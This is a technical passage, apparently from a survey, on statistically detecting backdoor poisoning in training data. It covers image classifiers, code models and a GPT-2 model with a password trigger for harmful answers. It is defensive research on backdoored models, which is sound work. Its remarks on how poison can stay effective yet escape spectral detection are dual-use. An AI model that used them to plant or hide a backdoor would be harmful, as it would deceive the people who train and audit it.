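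When a class has strong clean directions of its own, poison may not raise λ₁ unless it adds more variance than the clean data has in those directions. If the published singular values for the birds belong to the data matrix, the top clean eigenvalue is 285 and the second is about 249. The 500 poisoned aeroplanes had a shift of about 68, which adds a variance of about 380 along Δ and so raises λ₁. With the same shift, 250 images would have added only about 210. Unless clean birds already vary a good deal along Δ, the poisoned eigenvalue would then have been the third largest, and λ₁ would have barely changed. For the cats, where the top clean eigenvalue is 207 and the shift about 81, 250 images would still have added about 300, enough to raise λ₁. A test of λ₁ alone can therefore miss a poisoned group far above the critical size, so the defender has to test the later eigenvalues as well.

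## How published poison detectors choose their cut-offs

Most published defences against backdoor poisoning assume that the data contain poison and set only how much to delete, so they always discard good examples when the data are clean. A smaller number test whether poison is present, using cut-offs on cluster shape, on the curvature of the loss, or on a score's rank among clean scores. These can leave clean data intact, but few of their cut-offs have a known false-alarm rate.

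### Deleting a fixed share of the data

Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples from each class. Their full results for the residual network cover 18 backdoors, each planted once with 250 poisoned images and once with 500.

| Poisoned images added | Images deleted from the target class | Poisoned images caught, all 18 runs | Clean images lost from the target class, average |
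|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 375 | 97.4% | 131 |
| 500 | 750 | 99.8% | 251 |

Almost all the misses came from backdoors that the network had learned poorly. With 250 poisoned images, 116 survived across the 18 runs, and 113 of those were in the six runs where the network assigned fewer than 90% of marked test images to the attacker's class before removal. In each of the other 12 runs, the backdoor worked at least 95% of the time and at most one poisoned image survived. A published detection rate therefore depends heavily on how strong the tested attacks were.

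Every one of these runs started from a poisoned data set. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, also note that the evaluation assumed knowledge of the target class. A defender without that knowledge has to clean all ten classes, and with a bound of 500 this deletes 15% of the training set. If the published runs cleaned only the target class, their good accuracy after retraining does not show how such a large deletion affects accuracy.

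SPECTRE, the later defence by Hayase and colleagues, first estimates the clean covariance with a robust method that a small group of outliers can barely influence. It then rescales the features so that every clean direction has about the same variance, which stops strong clean directions such as pose from hiding the poison. The algorithm still deletes 1.5 times an assumed number of poisoned examples, but it selects the target class itself, taking the class with the highest average outlier score. Deleting from one class instead of ten removes a tenth as many images from a clean CIFAR-10 data set. But one class always has the highest score, so SPECTRE selects a target class in clean data too. Turning this comparison into a test would require knowing how high the largest of ten clean scores usually is.

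### The same rule on source code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to models that predict a function's name from its code. Their triggers were pieces of code that never run, such as a print statement behind a condition that is always false. A fixed trigger is identical in every poisoned example, while a grammatical trigger varies at random according to a small set of rules. The attacker's target was either one fixed name or the correct name with an extra word in front.

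The output is a sequence of words, so there are no classes to process separately, and the algorithm ranks the whole training set at once. It scores each example by the length of its projection onto the top ten directions of the covariance instead of the top one, because complicated triggers may shift the features along several directions. It then deletes the highest-scoring examples, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples. The table shows the share of poisoned examples it caught when the target was one fixed name. The sequence model reads code as a string of tokens, and the tree model reads paths through the code's syntax tree.

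| Model and language | Features | 1% poison, fixed trigger | 1% poison, grammatical | 5% poison, fixed trigger | 5% poison, grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model, Java | Encoder output | 99.6% | 3.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Sequence model, Java | Attention vectors | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequence model, Python | Encoder output | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequence model, Python | Attention vectors | 56.6% | 35.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
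| Tree model, Java | Encoder output | 0% | 0% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| Tree model, Java | Attention vectors | 64.5% | 34.2% | 96.9% | 96.0% |

Depending on the choice of features, the rule caught anywhere from all of the poison to none of it, and no single choice worked for both models. The defender also cannot tell whether the rule worked, because the procedure reports the same number of deletions either way. At 1% poison, the Java training set holds about 495,000 examples, and the rule deletes about 7,400 of them. With the fixed trigger and encoder output, nearly 5,000 of the deleted examples were poisoned, and with the grammatical trigger about 190 were.

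Catching most of the poison did not always stop the attack. In the tree model at 5% poison, detection using the attention vectors caught 96% of the examples with grammatical triggers, but a model retrained on the remaining data still produced the attacker's name for 31.6% of triggered inputs.

Ten directions became the usual setting for code models. Le and colleagues compared it with alternatives in 252 runs, testing nine attacks under 28 settings each. The settings varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the features, and the share of data deleted (10% or 15%). The attacks used fixed triggers, grammatical triggers, or adaptive triggers that change with the surrounding code. Without a defence, every attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, even at a 1% poisoning rate. The table shows attack success after deletion and retraining.

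| Attack | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|
| All three triggers, 1% poison | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive, 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Grammatical, 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Adaptive, 10% | 39% | 14% |
| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical, 10% | 100% | 99% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that the best one lowered attack success by 41.67 percentage points on average. Their table shows lower attack success in only five scenarios, by an average of 50 points, and in one of those the improvement was a single point. The results for the best settings are also optimistic, because choosing them required measuring attack success, which a defender can do only if they have the trigger.

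The number of directions mattered most at low poison rates. At 1% poison, settings with ten or more directions left an average attack success of 11%, against 98% with three or fewer. This fits the earlier finding that a small poisoned group can sit below the leading clean directions, where a test of λ₁ alone would miss it. Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions at higher rates, but the evidence is weak. The averages were 76% and 82% at 5% poison, and 90% and 92% at 10%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

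Deleting 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success from 78% to 67%. (The text of the paper gives the gain as 24.45%, which does not match its table.)

The "false positive rate" in this literature differs from a test's false-alarm rate, which is how often the test would call a clean data set poisoned. Le and colleagues, following earlier work on code models, define the false positive rate as the share of flagged examples that are clean. When a rule deletes 15% of a data set containing 1% poison, this share is at least 93%, even if the rule finds every poisoned example. On clean data it is always 100%.

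Their experiment with a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, used 1% poison and compared 10 directions with 50. Attack success fell from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one, but stayed at 100% for the fixed one. These figures are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests very few test examples, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Cut-offs on cluster size and shape

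Activation clustering can report that a class is clean. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reduce the features of each class to about ten dimensions and split the class in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so as to minimise the squared distances from the examples to their nearest centre. One rule then compares the sizes of the clusters. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned group forms a small cluster. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters separate. For one example it is

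(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the other. The detector compares the average over the class with a cut-off, typically around 0.1.

The effect of that cut-off depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For white noise, splitting a clean class in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.06 in ten dimensions and 0.12 in five, so a cut-off of 0.1 would flag every clean class in five dimensions and none in ten. Using more dimensions can also make a poisoned group harder to detect. If k-means isolated the 250 poisoned examples of the running example, with a shift of 5σ, the silhouette would be about 0.2 after reduction to the ten leading directions, but only 0.012 in all 512 dimensions.

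K-means may not isolate the poisoned group. Splitting off a group with share ε and shift Δ reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by about ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Cutting a Gaussian class in half reduces it by 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance along the direction of the cut. In the running example, both reductions are close to σ² after the features are reduced to ten directions, so k-means may instead cut the clean examples in half and leave the poisoned ones on one side. The top-eigenvalue test detects the same group easily when the features are white noise. The size rule can also flag a clean class, because a class with a rare but distinct subgroup, such as birds photographed in flight, can look just like a poisoned one.

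*SCRUB-FL* skips this decision. It works in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without sharing their data. Each client splits every class in two and always marks the smaller cluster as suspicious, which in white noise is nearly half the class. The client also marks examples whose spectral score is more than κ standard deviations above the mean. The score is the projection itself, not its square, so in white noise this rule marks 2.3% of examples at κ = 2 and 0.13% at κ = 3. The 4.6% given earlier applies to squared scores. Because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, a poisoned group can lie on the negative side, where this one-sided cut-off misses it.

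Clients in *SCRUB-FL* keep the marked examples and use them to train a generator of suspicious images, which the server later uses to make the shared model unlearn the backdoor. The reported attack success fell as low as 3.88%, with accuracy above 91%, so marking clean data seems to have done limited harm there. But honest clients mark suspicious examples too, so the server cannot tell from the marks which clients hold poison.

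### Curvature of the loss as an indicator

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, look for poison in the trained model's input Hessian instead of in its features. The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the input values, averaged over a data set. Its top eigenvector is the direction of change to the input along which the loss curves most. For a CIFAR-10 image, this eigenvector has 3,072 entries, one per pixel and colour channel, so it can be displayed as a picture.

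A short argument shows why a trigger should appear there. A trigger changes a few input values and raises the loss on the true label by a large amount δL. If the first derivative of the loss is close to zero, the second-order term has to supply the whole increase. For a trigger that changes s values by an amount a each, this requires an eigenvalue of about

2δL / (a²s).

With ten classes and a backdoored model that gives the target class 99% probability, δL is about 6.8. A trigger that changes four values by one unit then needs an eigenvalue of about 3.4. The argument assumes that the trigger does not overlap with the directions in which the loss already curves strongly.

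Granziol and Flynn marked 10% of the MNIST handwritten digits outside the target class with a small cross and relabelled them. The cross was plainly visible in the poisoned model's top eigenvector, and the second eigenvector looked the same as a clean model's first. Poison thus adds a new direction at the top, as it did in the singular values published by Tran and colleagues.

Clean models also have outlier eigenvalues, so a large eigenvalue is weak evidence of poisoning. In linear regression with one output per class, the input Hessian can have as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are classes. Granziol and Flynn suggest that regulators could use the spectrum as a quantifiable criterion, but their experiments mostly compare one poisoned model with one clean model and do not estimate how often clean models look poisoned. Their defence for MNIST blurs the brightest pixels of the top eigenvector,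 and it leaves open whether the cut-off should be a number picked by hand, an elbow in the plot of intensities or an absolute threshold.

The signal also weakened in larger settings. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gap in the spectrum vanished at poison fractions where the backdoor still worked. In a small GPT-2 experiment where a password unlocked harmful answers, the password's tokens rose from below 30,000th place in the top eigenvector to between 57th and 97th. The highest-ranked token still had a value about 40 times larger, so checking only the top few tokens would have missed the password.

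Granziol and Flynn do use random matrix theory, but to predict how well an attack works, not how clean data scatter. Their model fits a linear regression to white noise with random labels, then shifts a fraction θ of the examples by a vector of length α and changes their labels. Without regularisation, the average response to the trigger is

2α²θ / (1 + α²θ).

The product α²θ is nearly the same quantity that sets the spike in the covariance of the inputs, so their formulas show how well a backdoor can work at the limit of spectral detection. With 5,000 examples, 512 inputs and 5% poison, a spike at the critical size of 1.32 corresponds to an attack that succeeds about 93% of the time, where chance is 50%. A spike of 1.16 corresponds to about 80% success, though at that size the λ₁ test, in large samples, flags poisoned data no more often than clean data. Learned features may amplify the trigger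 and make it easier to detect, but in this model a backdoor can be effective and still be undetectable by spectral methods.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, extends the analysis to kernel regression, which behaves like a very wide neural network. A cluster of poisoned examples then creates an eigenvalue equal to

R × (the change in the prediction)².

The factor R depends on the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale L, it is r²/L⁴, where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned cluster. Halving r cuts the eigenvalue to a quarter but barely changes the prediction. An attack can therefore stay effective while its contribution to the curvature shrinks toward zero.

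*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* measures how closely the top eigenvector resembles the trigger by the cosine similarity between them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute this. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor became effective before the eigenvector began to resemble the trigger as the poison fraction rose. At still higher fractions the resemblance collapsed, although the backdoor still worked.

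Granziol also warns that the spike may shrink for detectors that use feature covariances. Late in training, the last-layer features of all examples with the same label tend to gather around one point, and poisoned examples carry the target label. On CIFAR-10 at 1% poison, the trigger moved images of another class towards the target class in the layer before the output. If the poisoned and clean examples merge there, the shift Δ and the spike both shrink. Granziol does not quantify the effect. Tran and colleagues got their best results slightly earlier in the network, at the second-to-last residual unit.

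### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration ranks a new score among scores from clean data, as in the earlier comparison with clean reference sets. This gives a cut-off with a guaranteed false-positive rate for any score. The guarantee applies to whatever the score describes, such as a single example or a whole dataset.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, choose a cut-off that guarantees a false-alarm rate for single inputs that arrive after deployment. A guaranteed rate of 1% means that the detector flags about one clean input in a hundred. It does not measure how likely the detector is to call a clean model or a clean class poisoned.

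A defender might try to turn a cut-off for single examples into an alarm for a whole class by counting flags. Suppose the defender uses 1,000 clean scores to set a cut-off meant to flag 1% of clean examples, then applies it to 5,000 new examples of one class. A clean class should produce about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of 7 if the true rate is exactly 1%. But the true rate depends on which 1,000 scores were used, and this raises the standard deviation to about 17. If the defender sounds an alarm above 66 flags, expecting a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean class triggers it roughly 15% of the time. Setting the cut-off from more clean scores would reduce the problem.

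*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) is a certified detector that judges whether a whole model is backdoored. It adds random noise to images from every class and measures how strongly the model's predictions concentrate in a single class. A backdoored model tends to show this concentration if its trigger works even under noise. CBD calibrates its verdict using scores from models that the defender trains on a small clean data set. The method gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate and conditions under which it is certain to detect an attack.

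When small random triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, *CBD* detected 98% of the attacked models on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs. Its guarantee covered 98% of the attacked models on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet. Larger or more noise-sensitive triggers are harder to certify, so these conditions favour the detector.

The bound on false positives holds only if the defender's clean models are comparable to the model under inspection. A supplier may have trained that model on more data, for longer or with a different recipe, and any of these can move a clean score outside the calibrated range. If the cut-off is the highest clean score, 19 clean models give a 5% false-alarm rate only on average, as with clean reference sets. The defender needs 59 to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 5%.

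Conformal methods control false alarms but cannot make a weak signal detectable, and some attackers design their poison to leave only a weak spectral trace.

### Tracy–Widom cut-offs

No published poison detector appears to both set its cut-off from Tracy–Widom quantiles and report how often clean models exceed it. The spectral detectors compute the top direction of the feature covariance but never test the size of its eigenvalue. The conformal detectors control false positives, but for other statistics. The Oxford papers use random matrix theory, but not to set a threshold.

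Even papers that report false alarms have usually tested few clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tested six, and none raised an alarm after rescaling. With no alarms in six models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 clean models with no alarms.

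## Testing many classes and acting on an alarm

A defender with a ten-class data set runs at least ten tests. If all ten classes are clean and their results are independent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the threshold is at the bulk edge, about 17% of clean white-noise classes exceed it, and the probability of at least one alarm rises to 84%. Testing each class at five layers and four training checkpoints makes 200 tests, and 200 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate would almost always produce an alarm on clean data.

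### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α by running each of m tests at α/m. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (Hemerik, 2026, in *Multiple Testing*).

For ten classes and an overall rate of 5%, each class gets a rate of 0.5%. The Airy approximation to the right tail of F₁ puts the upper 0.5% point at about 2.42, so the threshold for 5,000 examples with 512 features is

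1.7419 + 2.42 × 0.00724 ≈ 1.759,

compared with 1.749 for a single test. The correction costs little power because the right tail of F₁ is thin. According to the Gaussian formula, which is rough this close to the critical size, the spike that the test catches half the time rises from about 1.37 to 1.40. With 200 tests the threshold is 1.770 and that spike is about 1.43.

Two refinements can flag more classes. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and flags classes until the k-th p-value exceeds α/(m − k + 1). The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the classes with the k smallest p-values. The table applies the three methods to invented p-values for ten classes, with α = 5%. The five classes not listed have p-values above 0.21.

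| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.2100 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni flags one class, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of flagging any clean class at or below 5%, however many other classes are poisoned. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged classes that are clean. This weaker guarantee suits a defender who screens hundreds of classes and can tolerate a few needless investigations.

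Holm adds nothing if the only question is whether the data set contains poison, because its first step is the Bonferroni test. There is also usually no second poisoned class for it to detect, because the standard backdoor attack targets a single class.

### Classes, layers and checkpoints of one network

The tests on one network are not independent, because one set of weights, trained on all ten classes, computes the features for every class. If the layer has unequal variances or examples of very different length, all the clean classes tend to give high values together.

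Layers depend on each other more strongly, because the same examples pass through all of them. In networks that are large relative to their training set, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*) found long runs of consecutive layers in which the same small group of images dominates the first principal component, the direction of the top eigenvector. Alarms from five such layers are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

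Checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, share their examples and much of their weights, but they are not interchangeable. Nguyen and colleagues found that the run of similar layers appears early in training, while the images that dominate it keep changing substantially.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence between tests, but they become too strict when the tests give similar results. If ten layers always gave the same p-value, a Bonferroni test at 5% would have a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%.

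- Šidák's correction runs each test at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is 0.512% for ten tests at 5%. It assumes independence and can raise too many false alarms when p-values are negatively correlated. It lowers the threshold by only about 0.0001 in the running example, so there is little reason to take the risk.
- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values. It can fail badly under positive dependence. With ten layers that always agree, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm whenever the shared p-value is below 0.208, which is about 21% of the time.
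- Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and under a form of positive dependence. Without that condition the false discovery rate can be substantially worse, as *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes. Positive dependence is plausible among the classes of one network, but a defender can't easily check it.
- The Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or 2.93 for ten tests, and is valid under any dependence. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes the cost as substantial conservatism and lower power. With ten classes its cut-offs are stricter than Holm's for the four smallest p-values, so a defender who expects few poisoned classes gains nothing from it.

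Resampling avoids the loss of power by measuring the dependence between the test statistics. Hemerik describes the maxT method, which recomputes all the statistics on each resampled data set and compares the observed values with the largest statistic from each resample. On a data set with 4,088 hypotheses, maxT rejected 74 and Holm's method rejected 53.

The ranking test against clean reference sets extends to several layers in the same way:

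1. Run the suspect class and K clean sets of the same size and label through the same network.
2. At each layer, express every set's λ₁ as a number of standard deviations from the mean of all K + 1 sets, including the suspect one.
3. Keep the largest of these numbers for each set.
4. Raise an alarm if the suspect class has the largest number of all.

The false-alarm rate is 1/(K + 1) no matter how the layers or checkpoints depend on one another, because the procedure treats all the sets alike.

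All of these corrections need a valid p-value for each test. In the earlier example with feature variances of 0.9 and 1.1, about 99% of clean classes exceed the Bonferroni threshold of 1.759.

### What share of alarms are real

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common poison is, as well as on the detector's false-alarm rate and power.

Suppose a defender screens 10,000 data sets, 1% of them poisoned, using a test with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test catches 90 of the 100 poisoned sets and also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

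With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the same power, about 10 clean sets trigger an alarm, and 90% of alarms are real. But a stricter threshold lowers the power for weak signals. By the Gaussian formula, a spike of about 1.44 in the running example gives 90% power at a 5% false-alarm rate and roughly 67% at 0.1%. With 67% power, 87% of alarms are still real, because the false-alarm rate falls by a factor of 50 while power falls by about a quarter.

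The table gives the share of alarms that are real for other base rates, with power fixed at 90%.

| Share of data sets poisoned | False-alarm rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

Nobody knows the true base rate for a given supplier, so the table mainly shows how strong the evidence has to be. An alarm multiplies the odds of poison by the detector's power divided by its false-alarm rate. This factor is 18 at a 5% false-alarm rate and 900 at 0.1%.

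This calculation assumes that clean data sets differ from the null model only by chance. Suppose that 10% of clean data sets contain a harmless group distinct enough to raise an alarm at any reasonable threshold. The defender then gets about 1,000 false alarms even at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and only 8% of alarms are real. A stricter threshold barely changes this, so the defender has to find out what caused each outlier.

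### Innocent causes of an outlier

**Legitimate subgroups.** Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, computed principal components for each class from the features of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the hummingbird class, the second component picked out photographs with a bird feeder. A feeder was visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. By the mixture formula, the spike's excess over 1 is 2.7 times as large for a group of 15% as for a group of 5% with the same shift.

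The classifier labelled photographs of empty feeders as hummingbirds, so the feeder worked like a trigger although nobody had planted it. Two human labellers found 322 such features in 233 classes. These counts don't give a false-alarm rate, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose components by how confidently the classifier responded to them and did not test eigenvalue sizes.

**Data-source artefacts.** *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) traces one such feature to a stock-photo agency whose watermark is common in ImageNet's "granny smith" apple class and apparently in no other. Adding the watermark to other images made the classifier mistake more of them for apples. A spectral test can flag a batch of images from one agency just as it would flag a batch from an attacker.

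Ordinary labelling mistakes can shift a group's mean without any trigger. In the running example, if 2% of a class is mislabelled images from one other class, the mixture formula gives a spike above the critical size once their mean is about 4σ from the rest.

Six identical copies of one ordinary example act like a single example 2.4 times the usual length in a class of 5,000 with 512 features. They raise λ₁ to about 1.81, ten Tracy–Widom units above the centre. A scraped data set can easily contain six copies of a popular image.

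The images that dominate the first component can depend on the training run. In the networks Nguyen and colleagues studied, these images shared simple properties, such as a blue background. When they retrained the same architecture from another random starting point, images with white backgrounds dominated instead. The test images came from all classes, so the effect within a single class may be weaker.

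It may be impossible, even in principle, to fully separate these causes from poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the data, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. The paper's detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. That assumption might fail, since a harmless feature such as the bird feeder can also be strong.

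### The precedent in genetics

Patterson, Price and Reich (2006) proposed the Tracy–Widom test for finding subgroups in a sample of people in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, and geneticists have used it on real data since. Their data table has one row per person and one column per genetic marker, and each entry counts the copies of a variant that person carries. A mixture of two populations raises one eigenvalue, as a poisoned group does in a class.

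They estimated the noise level from the data and replaced the number of markers with a smaller effective number to allow for correlation between neighbouring markers. They ran 1,000 simulations for 100 people with 5,000 markers and another 1,000 for 200 people with 50,000 markers, all without subgroups. The p-values fitted the Tracy–Widom law closely. On real data, the significant eigenvectors agreed well with the known population labels, which the test had not used.

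Some significant outliers had causes other than ancestry. In data from African populations, the fourth eigenvector separated some San individuals from other San individuals because the sample included relatives who should have been left out. In a medical study, an unexplained eigenvector correlated with the plates the laboratory used to process the samples. Relatives and plate effects correspond to duplicates and data-source artefacts in a training set. Patterson and colleagues therefore tried to explain every significant eigenvector before interpreting any as ancestry.

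Geneticists also have better reason to trust the null model, because theory predicts that the true eigenvalues are equal in a population that mates at random. Patterson and colleagues point out that formally testing that hypothesis makes little sense in many other uses of principal components. No comparable theory predicts equal eigenvalues for the features of a clean class, so an outlier in network features is weaker evidence than an outlier in genetic data.

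Large samples make the problem worse because the test can detect smaller differences. With 1,000 people and 100,000 genetic markers, it can detect two equal-sized groups whose F_ST, a standard measure of genetic divergence, is 0.0001. The F_ST between northern and southern Europeans is about 0.006. Patterson and colleagues therefore predicted that most large human genetic data sets would show detectable structure. Larger classes of training images should likewise reveal more harmless subgroups.

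Geneticists later changed their practice. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis identifies five modifier loci of lung disease severity* kept only weakly correlated markers and one random member of each family before computing the components to be tested. The equivalent for a poison detector is to remove duplicates and near-duplicates before computing the components. In *Study of large and highly stratified population datasets*, Limpiti, Intarapanich and colleagues (2011) warned that nobody had adequately investigated the test's false alarms in large, complex data sets.

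### Following up an alarm

The checks below run from cheapest to most expensive.

1. **Inspect the extreme samples.** Project every example onto the top eigenvector and look at about 20 from each end, since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Compare them with a random sample of the class.

This works even when the groups overlap too much for clean removal. In the running example, the test catches a group of 250 with a shift of 3.2σ about 95% of the time. Under the white-noise model, about 19 of the 20 highest scorers on the poisoned side are then poisoned. Duplicates, a single extreme example, and wrong labels, such as aeroplanes among the birds, show up immediately. A one-pixel trigger may be missed, and Tran and colleagues remark that theirs is hard to see.

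A labeller working with Neuhaus and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to inspect and judge ten components of a class, using generated images that showed what each component responded to. If the source, date or annotator of each example is recorded, the defender should also test whether the projections differ between these groups, as the geneticists did with their laboratory plates.

2. **Retrain with another random seed.** If the outlier came from a quirk of one training run, a different group of examples should dominate the second network. A backdoor that predicts the label well should reappear with the same examples at the top. Legitimate subgroups can persist too, and Neuhaus and colleagues found that most of their spurious features carried over to other ImageNet classifiers. This check can therefore rule out a quirk but can't confirm poison. A later checkpoint of the same network is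 a poor substitute for retraining.

3. **Compare with a trusted sample.** Take clean examples with the same label from a source the attacker could not reach, run them through the network, and measure their variance along the suspect eigenvector. The direction is now fixed in advance, so the test no longer needs the Tracy–Widom law or more examples than features.

For the running example's group with a 5σ shift, 500 trusted examples are enough to distinguish poison from a natural group that the trusted sample also contains. If the group is poison, the variance of the trusted examples along the eigenvector is about 1.0 ± 0.06 in units of the noise level. If the group is a natural 5% of the class, the trusted sample contains it as well and the variance is about 2.0 ± 0.2. A low variance doesn't rule out a natural group, because a trusted sample from a different source would also lack a feature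 such as a stock-photo watermark.

Some defenders will want to confirm the attack by adding the suspected mark to images of other classes and checking whether the predictions change. If they do, the network has a vulnerability, but someone may not have put it there deliberately. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a VGG16 image classifier in which a small patch acts as a backdoor although the training data contained no poison. Retraining without the group may be sensible in either case, but accusing the supplier requires evidence of where the examples came from.

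### Choosing the false-alarm rate from the costs

The table shows the trade-off between missed attacks and needless investigations for 10,000 data sets, 100 of which are poisoned, each with a spike of 1.44. Its figures come from the Gaussian formula, so a defender should repeat the calculation by simulation.

| False-alarm rate | Poisoned data sets missed | Clean data sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
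| 5% | 10 | 495 |
| 1% | 19 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 10 |

Going from 0.1% to 1% catches 14 more poisoned data sets and flags 89 more clean ones, which is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about six times as much as a false alarm. Going from 1% to 5% is worthwhile only if it costs more than about 45 times as much. In general, raising α pays as long as

(poisoned sets gained) × (cost of a miss) > (clean sets added) × (cost of a false alarm).

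The choice of α matters mainly for poison near the critical size. For a strong spike, such as the earlier 2.19, the strictest α is best.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defender does next. If an alarm leads to a few minutes of looking at images, a false-alarm rate of 1% or even 5% is acceptable. The small loss of average accuracy on CIFAR-10 understates the harm of automatic deletion, because the deleted examples are not a random sample. If a harmless subgroup such as birds in flight caused the outlier, those images have the highest scores, and removing the top 375 could delete nearly all of a group of 250. The retrained network would then do worse on those images, though overall accuracy might hardly change.

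A defender can use a lenient threshold to decide which classes to inspect, then delete data or reject a supplier only if follow-up checks also indicate poisoning.
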